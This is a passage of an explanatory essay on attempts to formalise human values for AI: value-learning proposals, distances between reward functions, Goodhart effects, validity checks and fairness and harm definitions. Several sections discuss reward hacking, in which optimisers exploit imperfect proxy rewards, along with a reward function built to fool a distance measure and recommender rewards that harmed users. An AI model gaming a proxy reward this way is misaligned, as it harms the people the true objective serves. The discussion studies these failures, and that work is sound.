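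Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) also infers values from the program that a person embodies, but without idealised reflection. An AI system would look for its precursors, meaning agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It would pick out the human ones, infer what they are trying to achieve, and help them achieve it, using a bargaining rule if there are several.

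Roughly speaking, a utility function is a good candidate if it is simple and if a random way of behaving would seldom satisfy it as well as the person does. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee ten times in a row. If she wants tea, the chance that random choices would do as well is 1 in 1,024. If she wants coffee, random choices are certain to do at least as well, since she has done as badly as possible. So Kosoy's rule strongly favours tea. Like Ku's, it gets this result by assuming that people are competent. A drawback is that a utility function describing what Fred is pursuing today may well include the death of Steve.

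### Two models that start from psychology

Sotala objects that a utility function doesn't describe what goes on inside a person. For example, a drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. He proposes that values are concepts that people have come to associate with rewards, and therefore with good or bad feelings. These feelings can spread from one situation to others that might lead to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any situation in which a friend might invite her to the zoo. A reinforcement learning program does much the same when it assigns a lower value to a situation because it tends to lead to a bad one.

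A program that used this model would first learn what a person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and how she feels about each, and use the map to rank outcomes. Where her feelings conflict, it would predict how she would resolve the conflict by moral reasoning. For example, abortion may feel wrong to her when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman, and she may go back and forth until one side feels right. Sotala notes that the result could depend on which dilemma she considers first. If so, he suggests, the program might steer her towards whichever set of values is easiest to satisfy, provided her present values approve.

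Sotala acknowledges that his model isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He focuses on what people like rather than what they want, since the two can occur separately in the brain, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, offer a formal structure and leave it to others to fill in. A value such as fairness is at the top, more specific versions of it are below, and properties that a computer can check are at the bottom. Each item has an importance between −1 and 1, and in their example the importance of a general item is the average of those directly below it. To measure how well a behaviour fits the value, they multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, and take the average.

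Their running example is an app through which people ask their neighbours for help. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take. A group that supports older people rejected this, since older people often need help without being able to return it, and preferred to divide the work evenly among the volunteers. Suppose a community cares about both, giving balance an importance of 1 and even division 0.5, and satisfies them to degrees 0.5 and 0.9. Its score for fairness is

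(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

The formula for balance contains a mistake. The mothers wanted to discourage greedy members who ask for help and never offer it, but the formula divides requests by offers and gives a higher score the further the result is above 1. If the highest possible ratio is 10, a member who asks for help ten times for every offer she makes gets the top score of 1, and a member who offers ten times for every request gets −0.9. The version of the paper revised in February 2026 still has this error. Inverting the ratio would not fully fix the problem, because the best score would then go to members who give the most and ask for the least, not to those who balance the two.

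There are other definitions too. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay start from seven emotional systems that people share with other mammals, including fear, care and play. Eren Sezener looks for the simplest pair of programs that represent what a person values and how she acts on it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines this approach. Bill Hibbard proposes having simulated people rate possible futures between 0 and 1. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's coherent blended volition sounds like Yudkowsky's proposal but combines people's views differently. As Sotala describes it, AI systems would help people blend the essential elements of their divergent views into a compact and harmonious whole.

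### Do the proposals agree?

| Proposal | Whose values | Idealisation | Rule for combining people | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive | More knowledge, faster thought, better character, more shared experience | Act where strong and clear wishes agree | Models of everyone's brain |
| Indirect normativity (2012) | A simulated person | Practically unlimited time and computing power | Left to the simulated person | A precise model of her brain |
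| QACI | One user | A long chain of short periods of thought | Left to the user | Where the question and answer are in a model of the physical world |
| MetaEthical.AI | Adults whose brains are in the model | Each person's own standards for what to value | A compromise between their utility functions | A complete causal model of the world and the brains in it |
| PreDCA | The system's human precursors | None | Bargaining | Which agents could have prevented the system from existing |
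| Concepts with feelings attached | One person | Predicted moral reasoning | Left open | What she finds rewarding and how she feels about each concept |
| Value taxonomies | Any person or group | None | Left to future work | Properties a computer can check, and their importance |

Nobody appears to have published a proof that any two of these proposals are equivalent, or even that they agree on a limited class of cases. For most of them such a proof isn't yet possible, because at least one important step has been described only in words. Nobody can compare their outputs by running them either, because the most ambitious ones need impossible amounts of computing power or information.

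Church's and Turing's definitions of computability are equivalent because each system can imitate the other. That is enough because a function is Turing-computable if any machine computes it. Christiano's and Yudkowsky's definitions of human values could also imitate each other, but this proves much less. The simulated person in Christiano's definition could decide to output a program for coherent extrapolated volition, and the extrapolated people in Yudkowsky's could decide to replace it with Christiano's definition. But a specification of values has to give one particular answer, so the two procedures will still disagree unless the people in them actually choose to do this, and mathematicians can't prove that they would.

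In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting definitions might all lead to essentially the same endpoint, or might lead to several, each best by its own standard. He was content with either, as long as people end up in a good place to live. That is sensible if the goal is an acceptable future, but if there are several endpoints, reaching one doesn't show that it is what people really value.

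The proposals conflict on some points, so they can't all be right as they stand. The clearest conflict is over whether a specification should cover every choice. Coherent extrapolated volition leaves people to choose their own pizza toppings, whereas a utility function over complete outcomes has to rank a world with more mushrooms against a world with more onions, or treat them as equally good. These are different instructions, even if people end up eating the same toppings under both.

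The proposals also differ on whose preferences to include and how to combine them. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer one of two policies, 10% strongly prefer the other, and the rest don't care. Yudkowsky's rule may favour the 10%. Ku's first version used only rankings, so it couldn't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. In Leake's definition, a single user reflects for a thousand simulated years. She might decide to give everyone an equal say, but the definition doesn't require it.

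Whether a specification excludes Fred's plan to kill Steve can depend on how it idealises Fred's values. Yudkowsky excludes the plan because Fred would reject it if he hated less. Ku's program would exclude it because Fred's own standards condemn acting from hatred. Kosoy's rule could include it unless bargaining with Steve prevents that. If Fred did not object to his own hatred, Ku's program would have no basis for removing that hatred, but Yudkowsky could still hope that growing up with other people would change him.

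Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition claim a kind of convergence. Arbital describes four people who disagree about what a superintelligent machine should do. One thinks that any choice is just the programmer imposing his will, another wants liberal democratic values, a third wants a machine that can change and grow, and a fourth would let the machine work out what is right. Each conversation supposedly ends at coherent extrapolated volition. This would be impressive if four people had reached it separately, but the same page supplies all four opening positions, the replies to them and the conclusion, so it is closer to one argument presented in four ways.

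The proposals are not independent either. Christiano tried to formalise an idea of Bostrom's, Ku built on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and Sotala cites both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Leake's design has the same basic structure as Christiano's. The people who favour idealised reflection have read one another's work and discussed it on the same few websites, so their shared enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that it is right. Ku is a partial exception, because she says she began her work on the foundations of ethics long before she read theirs.

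Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, look much more independent. They draw on decades of social psychology and wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt at a formal model of human values for explicit use by computers, which suggests that they did not have Ku's program in mind. Their model also looks nothing like hers. It has no idealised reflection, and they think even fairness has no universal account, since different groups mean different things by it. So the proposals that resemble each other come mostly from people who had read the same work, and those developed separately have little in common.

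## How can formalisations of a value be compared and checked?

Reward functions for small artificial worlds are easier to compare than complete specifications of human values, because every state, action and number is explicit. Researchers can therefore prove when two such functions are equivalent, and measure how much they differ when they aren't.

### Five kinds of agreement

People might mean at least five things when they say that two specifications agree:

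- Same formula: the two definitions are written in the same way.
- Same verdict on every case: "n + n" and "2 × n" are different formulas, but they always give the same number. Church's and Turing's definitions agree in this sense.
- Same ranking of policies: the numbers may differ, but they put every possible way of behaving in the same order.
- Same best policy: the specifications agree about the best way to behave and may disagree about everything else.
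- Same verdicts on a sample: the specifications agree wherever someone has checked.

If two specifications meet one of the first three standards, they also meet the next one down. Agreement on a sample does not guarantee that they meet any of the other standards.

The difference between the third and fourth standards matters when circumstances change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. As long as A is available, the agent does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, which the user likes least.

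How much agreement people can establish depends on their evidence. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. They found that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her preferences than a person who doesn't. On the standard model of random mistakes, someone who chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time would choose it 95% of the time if her preference were three times as strong, so the frequencies show how strong her preference is. Someone who never makes a mistake would choose tea every time in both cases, so her choices show only the order of her preferences. Inferring strength this way depends on people's mistakes following the model exactly, which they surely don't.

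### Different numbers, same preferences

Imagine a delivery robot that earns nothing for the first of two steps and 10 for the second. Its designer wants to give it some credit earlier, so she assigns each place a number called a potential: 0 at the start, 5 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. She then adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

first step: 0 + (5 − 0) = 5

second step: 10 + (0 − 5) = 5.

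The rewards have changed from 0 and 10 to 5 and 5, but the total is still 10. Changing rewards in this way is called potential shaping. On longer routes, the robot gains the potential of each place when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so only the potentials of the start and the end affect the total. The robot can't choose where it starts, so if every route ends at a potential of 0, shaping changes the totals of all its possible routes by the same amount. When later steps count for less, the designer multiplies the potential of the next place by the discount factor before subtracting the potential of the current place.

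Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping doesn't change which policies are best in any environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best either.

Another change is harmless only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a shortcut takes the robot through either a park or a car park, each with probability 0.5. One reward function gives 10 for the park and 0 for the car park, another gives the reverse, and they are otherwise identical. Both give the shortcut an expected reward of 5, so they rank all policies in the same order. If the council then closes the park, the shortcut always leads through the car park, and is worth 0 under the first function and 10 under the second.

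Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. For any reward function, there is another that is equivalent to it in one environment but, in a second environment, gives any chosen expected reward to each action whose results differ between the two environments. Similarly, two definitions of privacy might agree about every case in a town where only the police have cameras, but disagree about almost every case once everyone has one.

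### Measuring the distance

Comparing two reward functions by subtracting their numbers can be badly misleading. A function that gives tea 0.01 and coffee 0 has almost the same numbers as one that gives tea −0.01 and coffee 0, but the first ranks tea higher and the second ranks coffee higher. If tea's value were 1 in one function and 1,000 in another, with coffee at 0 in both, the numbers would be very different but both functions would rank tea higher. A useful measure should therefore be zero for functions that differ only in ways that don't change which choice is best. Mathematicians call a distance that can be zero between different objects a pseudometric, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls pseudometrics ideal for identifying equivalent rewards for this reason.

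Gleave and colleagues introduced a pseudometric called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step puts each reward function into a standard form that removes potential shaping. Without discounting, the standard form of the reward for a move is

the reward for the move

\+ the average reward for leaving the place it leads to

− the average reward for leaving the place it starts from

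− the average reward for all moves.

Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen or the garden, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other. The second column below gives the original rewards, and the third gives the rewards after shaping with a potential of 0 in the kitchen and 2 in the garden.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −1 |
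| Kitchen to garden | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Garden to kitchen | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For the move from kitchen to garden, the calculation is 4 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 1 with the original rewards and 6 − 1 − 3 − 1 = 1 with the shaped ones. The standard forms are identical, which is how EPIC detects that the two functions are equivalent.

The second step calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two standard forms over some chosen spread of moves. The distance is

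√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either.

Gleave and colleagues proved that this distance limits regret. Regret is how much someone loses, as measured by one function, if she follows the policy that is best according to the other. But the limit can be very loose. Even if the chosen moves are spread evenly, one factor in it can be as large as the number of states squared, times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a world with 100 states and 4 actions.

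EPIC was also tested on a simulated maze, where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. An agent trained on the true reward scored about −5.2, where higher is better. Two learned reward functions were close to the true one, at EPIC distances of about 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them scored about −5.5 and −5.6. Two others were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored about −27 and −31. The close functions still gave much better results in a version of the maze with the wall in a different place. This is encouraging, but the test covered only four learned functions.

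Real applications usually have no true reward function to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking instead for clusters of similar reward functions learned by different methods or from different data. They think larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods have arrived at a similar result. The strength of this argument from convergence depends on how independent the methods are. All four learning methods in the maze used data generated from the true reward. If the data had contained a consistent mistake, the methods might have formed a tight cluster around it.

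### A stricter distance

EPIC compares rewards for every conceivable move, including those impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may give inaccurate values for moves unlike those it was trained on. It proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses information about how the environment works. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) showed that rewards for impossible moves can still affect DARD.

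They also found two faults in EPIC. It can give a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies in the same order in every environment. Its limit on regret also depends on the size of the rewards instead of on the difference between what the best and worst policies earn. If the worst policy earns 1,000 and the best earns 1,001, a loss of 1 is small relative to the rewards, even though it is the most the agent could lose.

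STARC, or standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances between reward functions in a given environment. Each removes the effects of potential shaping and of changes like the one with the park and the car park, adjusts for scale, and measures the remaining difference. The distance is zero if and only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. When it is small, choosing policies by one function never loses much reward under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, but when it is large, at least one such choice loses a lot.

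Skalse and colleagues proved that any two distances with both guarantees stay within fixed multiples of each other, and they call STARC essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the difference between reward functions. This is a small example of convergence, and it is more convincing than most because they stated what a good measure should do before proving that all such measures roughly agree. But two STARC distances can still give different answers about which of two reward functions is closer to a third.

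In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Results were less clear for a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distances by sampling. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.26 for a similar function, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order is correct, but the shaped version is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues say that this is not a fundamental problem if the aim is only to rank reward functions by closeness. It is still a serious problem for checking whether two formalisations agree.

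### Where ordinary agreement breaks down

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, Mirage, to make their method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. An agent that moves at random rarely visits that spot, and an expert heading for the goal visits it even less. Measured on random moves, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the four learned functions. But an agent trained on Mirage scored about −30. The distance rose to 0.40 when the researchers measured it on a mixture of random and expert moves, which included more visits to the spot.

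The same thing can happen with any specification checked on a sample of cases. Suppose two specifications agree about all but 100 of a million possible policies, and one of them greatly overrates those 100. Someone who checks a thousand policies at random has about a 90% chance of finding no disagreement, but a program that searches for the policy with the highest score under that specification will select one of the 100.

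Agreement can also break down gradually. For example, a school can offer up to six hours of lessons and up to six hours of exam practice a week. Each hour of lessons adds 2 to the value pupils get, and each hour of practice subtracts 1 because it bores them. Exam results rise by 2 for each hour of lessons and by 1 for each hour of practice. The school tries to raise its results as fast as possible, so it adds two hours of lessons for every hour of practice.

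| Lessons | Practice | Exam results | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The two measures rise together until the school runs out of time for lessons. After that, it can improve its results only by adding practice, which leaves the pupils worse off. Someone who studied only the schools in the first three rows would find a perfect correlation.

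Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain such reversals in much the same way. Pursuing an imperfect measure often helps at first, but can do harm once the agent reaches a limit on what it can do and has to change direction. They paired true reward functions with imperfect substitutes in several kinds of small environment, and increased how hard the agent pursued the substitute. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, though the rewards were randomly generated and the rate may differ for others. They also derived a rule for when to stop optimising to avoid the fall.

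Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward function unhackable if increasing its expected total can never reduce the expected total of the true one. If the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, this is possible only when the two functions rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. If the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, some substitutes are unhackable without being equivalent to the true function. Pursuing a hackable substitute can reduce the true total, but the result does not show that this reduction is likely or large, and a small STARC distance would limit its size.

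Comparisons of specifications should include the cases that a powerful optimiser would choose, as well as ordinary ones. If Maya and Tom have each formalised well-being, they can find the outcome that scores highest on Maya's definition and score it on Tom's, then do the reverse. This can reveal disagreements that a survey of everyday cases would miss, but not a mistake that both definitions share. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that even careful design often fails to prevent such problems, and mentions recommender systems whose hand-designed rewards harmed their users.

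### Checking a definition against people's judgements

To check whether a formalisation fits its target, people have to compare it with something other than another formalisation. Ethicists usually use a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with a principle and some judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until the principle and judgements fit together.

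Suppose Priya wants a formula for splitting the rent of a shared flat fairly. She starts with equal shares, then notices that one room is tiny and makes each share proportional to room size. She also feels that the person who found the flat should pay less. On reflection, she decides that this feeling is gratitude and has nothing to do with fairness, so she drops the judgement and keeps the formula.

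Letting principles correct judgements is reasonable, because people sometimes judge cases wrongly, but it makes the final fit weaker evidence. If Priya can discard any judgement that conflicts with her formula, she can make almost any formula fit. She can partly guard against this by writing down her judgements about twenty cases before she starts and setting ten of them aside until the formula is finished. That would not help if all twenty judgements came from the same prejudice. Someone who started from different judgements could also reach a different equilibrium.

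Psychologists have a similar problem when they try to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. The computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach have recommended the same approach for fairness. Three parts of it are especially useful here, and the neighbourhood help app illustrates them:

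- Content validity: the measure should cover everything that belongs to the notion and nothing that doesn't. A score based only on requests and offers leaves out need, which is why the group that supports older people rejected it.
- Convergent validity: the measure should agree with other measures of the same thing. If the neighbours all consider one member greedy and the formula gives her the top score, something is wrong. This check would have exposed the upside-down formula for balance.
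- Discriminant validity: the measure should not agree too closely with measures of other things. If members' scores for fairness almost exactly match how much free time they have, the formula may be measuring free time.

Convergent validity has the same weakness as any other argument from agreement, because all the measures could share an error. Checking discriminant validity can help find some of these errors. If five measures of fairness agree with one another but agree just as well with a measure of wealth, they probably all measure wealth.

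Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, argue that a formal model should be reasonably related to the value it represents and useful for a purpose that supports that value. They want the people a model affects to be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it, and don't think the designer's own sense that her formula is related to fairness is enough. They also include people's ability to contest a model among four aims of good design. This is a sensible safeguard, because the people affected often know about cases the designer has never considered. But it makes checking slower and less conclusive than in mathematics, because different groups may raise incompatible objections.

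### Lists of requirements

One can also check a formalisation against a list of properties that any good one should have, instead of testing its verdicts one at a time. Sotala's *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (2015) lists eight for a model of one person's values. The model should be useful for making AI systems safe, psychologically realistic, specific enough to test, and consistent with what psychology and related fields have established. It should explain how values influence behaviour. It should also allow for inner conflict, for values that change, and for new situations that call for a compromise, as the invention of the aeroplane did over landowners' rights to the air above their land.

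Sotala applied the list to Sezener's proposal, which treats a person's values as the program in her brain that generates rewards. If the proposal is correct, it does well on usefulness because it gives an equation for the probability that any given program is the right one. No computer could solve the equation exactly, though approximations might be possible. The proposal does worse on the rest of the list. Assuming a single source of rewards is probably an oversimplification, the model is too general to test, and it treats values as fixed. It also has no obvious way to deal with inner conflict or new situations. Sotala still called it a nice step forward, as the only attempt he knew of.

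Such a list can show what is missing from a proposal, but meeting every criterion would not show that the proposal is correct. An accurate model of a sadist could meet all eight. A list can also favour the ideas of the person who writes it. Sotala mentions at the end that he already had a model in mind that he thought could meet all his criteria. He asked readers to suggest changes to the list, which is a partial remedy.

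### What a proof assistant can verify

The philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to derive a moral principle from the mere fact that people act for reasons. In outline, his argument is as follows. I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. I must therefore claim a right to them. Everyone who acts for purposes can reason the same way, so they all have this right.

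Philosophers have argued about this for decades. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates the argument into a form that Isabelle can check. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every step follows logically from the stated assumptions and definitions.

The translation required several choices, including which logic of obligation to use. Suppose that Fred ought not to break his promise, but if he does, he ought to apologise. Some simple logics turn ordinary pairs of duties like this into paradoxes, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose one that doesn't. They also needed a way to handle the word "I", because each agent has to go through Gewirth's argument from her own point of view. For this they used the philosopher David Kaplan's idea that a sentence is valid if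 it is true no matter who says it and in what circumstances.

A companion program called Nitpick searched for counterexamples. For instance, it found one to the claim that whatever is the case ought to be the case, which showed that the chosen logic doesn't imply that claim. If it did, its obligations would be meaningless. During this work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and fixed some minor problems in Gewirth's argument, and their corrected version is logically valid.

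This is an achievement, because people often overlook gaps in long arguments. But Isabelle can't determine whether freedom is necessary for every purpose, or whether the formal symbol for a right matches what people mean by a right. If the step from "I need this" to "I have a right to this" doesn't follow from the earlier steps, someone can add an assumption that makes it follow, and Isabelle will accept the new proof. The benefit is that the assumption is then explicit. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they didn't set out to defend Gewirth's theory, and they could presumably encode a rival theory with equal care. Two valid arguments can have contradictory conclusions if they start from different premises.

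### Errors in the specification

Engineers who prove programs correct face the same difficulty in a simpler form. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. She should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

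This mistake is easy to find in a one-line specification but much harder to find in a thousand-page one. The parts of a specification can also interfere with one another. If it covers thirty separate concerns, there are 435 pairs that might conflict, and a proof may have to deal with each of them. A complicated specification is therefore one of the biggest risks in this kind of engineering. A complete specification of human values would be an extreme case, because nobody designed those values to be easy for a programmer to describe.

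One way to find such mistakes is to try to prove a larger theorem that relies on the specification. Suppose the sorted list is part of a phone directory, and the programmer tries to prove that a search will find everyone on the original list. She will fail, because her specification of sorting allows names to disappear, and she will see from the failure what she left out. Once she has proved the larger theorem, nobody needs to trust the specification of sorting, because any mistake still in it doesn't affect what the theorem guarantees about the directory.

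It might therefore be possible to leave human values out of the main specification of an AI system. The system could build a detailed model of what people want, and its designers would prove that using the model helps to achieve some more basic goal. This would greatly simplify the specification, but someone would have to find a goal that is easier to state than human values and that people would still be happy to see achieved. The purpose of a phone directory is easy to state, but if the goal is that people's lives go well, specifying it still involves specifying human values.

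Smaller theorems can still be useful. Anyone who tried to prove that a help app member who only takes can't get the top score for balance would have found the mistake in the formula almost at once. Designers could collect many such statements about a value, each short enough for ordinary people to judge, and check whether a proposed specification implies them. If it doesn't imply one of them, either the specification or that statement is wrong. Passing every check would rule out only the mistakes that someone had thought of.

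### Could someone squeeze a value?

A squeezing argument would do better, because it would cover every case at once. For fairness, it would need one condition that is clearly sufficient, another that is clearly necessary, and a proof that the same arrangements satisfy both.

This is possible in very simple cases. Two people with equal claims have to divide a whole cake, and each cares only about getting as much as possible. Giving each of them half is clearly fair. A division is clearly unfair if one of them would rather have the other's piece. If neither would, the pieces must be the same size, so each person has half. "Fair", "half each" and "neither would rather swap" therefore all describe the same division.

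The argument works because the description of the case already settles everything people usually argue about. If one of the two people baked the cake and the other hasn't eaten all day, people will disagree about whether half each is fair, and then neither condition is clearly correct.

In other cases, people may accept both the necessary and the sufficient condition but find that many options meet only the necessary one. Suppose a town has to choose between three plans that affect only Ann and Ben. Plan A gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing, plan B gives them 5 each, and plan C gives them 4 each. A plan that was best for both would clearly be a good choice, but there isn't one. A plan is clearly a bad choice if another is better for both, which rules out C because B is better for both. Plans A and B meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and people disagree about which of them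 to choose.

There doesn't seem to be a squeezing argument for any value that people seriously dispute. To produce one, somebody would have to narrow the informal notion until people agreed on both conditions. Logicians did this with "what can be computed" without losing the notion they were interested in. But if someone narrowed "fair" until nobody disagreed about it, the result might cover little more than how to divide a cake.

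## What happened when several people formalised the same value?

We can check whether different formalisations of a disputed value agree, even without a squeezing argument for it. Researchers have formalised fair prediction, harm and fair bargaining in several ways.

### Fair predictions

Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One such tool, Northpointe's COMPAS, gives scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labelled low-risk.

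Defenders of COMPAS preferred other measures. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk label reoffended at about the same rate. Flores and colleagues showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analysed the data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their facts right.

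Four quantities explain how this is possible. Each describes one group of defendants:

- Base rate (p): the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the proportion of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- False positive rate (FPR): the proportion of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk label anyway.
- False negative rate (FNR): the proportion of people who reoffend despite a low-risk label, out of all those who reoffend.

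Northpointe wanted the positive predictive value to be the same for both groups, a condition statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica objected that the false positive and false negative rates differed between the groups.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of them have a high-risk label. For each of these true positives, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

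FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a city's courts score 1,000 people from the north and 1,000 from the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label, reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| High-risk label, don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
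| PPV | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FNR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The formula gives the same results: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the north and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the south. Among people who won't reoffend, northerners are four times as likely as southerners to get a high-risk label. The designer could set the FPR to 0.1 in both groups and leave the FNR at 0.2, but then 89% of northerners with a high-risk label would reoffend, compared with 67% of southerners. Judges would then have good reason to treat the same label differently depending on where the defendant lived.

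In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because black defendants had a lower false negative rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Let y be the average score of those who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

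p × y + (1 − p) × x = p,

or equivalently (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, this can hold in both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every prediction is perfect. So the three conditions are compatible only if the base rates are equal or nobody ever makes a mistake. Satisfying them approximately requires being close to one of these exceptions. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to computers.

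Chouldechova mentions that a third team, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, was working on the same conflict at the same time. So the researchers converged on a theorem about definitions of fairness, not on a definition.

One reply is that people use the measures to answer different questions. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant labelled high-risk is to reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who has no intention of reoffending wants to know how likely he is to be labelled high-risk anyway, which is the FPR. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) similarly separates building a fair model from making just decisions, and notes that calibration concerns only the scores, not how people use them.

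Both sides' numbers can be correct because they measure different things. But the city still has to decide which numbers to equalise, and the answer may depend on what the label is for. Suppose a high-risk label means three years in prison instead of one. In the example, northerners who would not have reoffended then spend an average of 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.3 years longer in prison than similar southerners. If the label instead gets people help finding work, a false positive does much less harm. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

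All these measures could also share an error. They depend on a record of who reoffended, but Kleinberg and colleagues say such tools predict future arrest. If the police arrest northerners more readily for the same offences, the record exaggerates the difference between the base rates. A tool could satisfy any of the definitions according to that record and still be unfair.

### Harm

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved notions. Ten years later, two teams tried to define harm using causal models, which are sets of equations for working out what would have happened if something had been different.

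A popular informal account holds that an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made this precise by comparing the action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility),

averaged over whatever is uncertain.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) used a default utility instead. They define an event as harming someone if her utility ends up below the default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they ask what would have happened under the alternative, and they may hold other facts as they actually were.

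Both definitions handle some awkward cases well. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action, and Beckers and colleagues take Bob's utility without the clubs as the default utility, so Alice does no harm under either definition.

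The definitions give different results for an example that Richens and colleagues use to motivate theirs. A disease kills half of those who have it. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both drugs save 80% of patients, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the mild one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) analyses the same example and gets different numbers.

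| Choice | Survive | Patients it harms (Richens and colleagues) | Patients it harms (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Risky drug | 80% | 10% | 20% |

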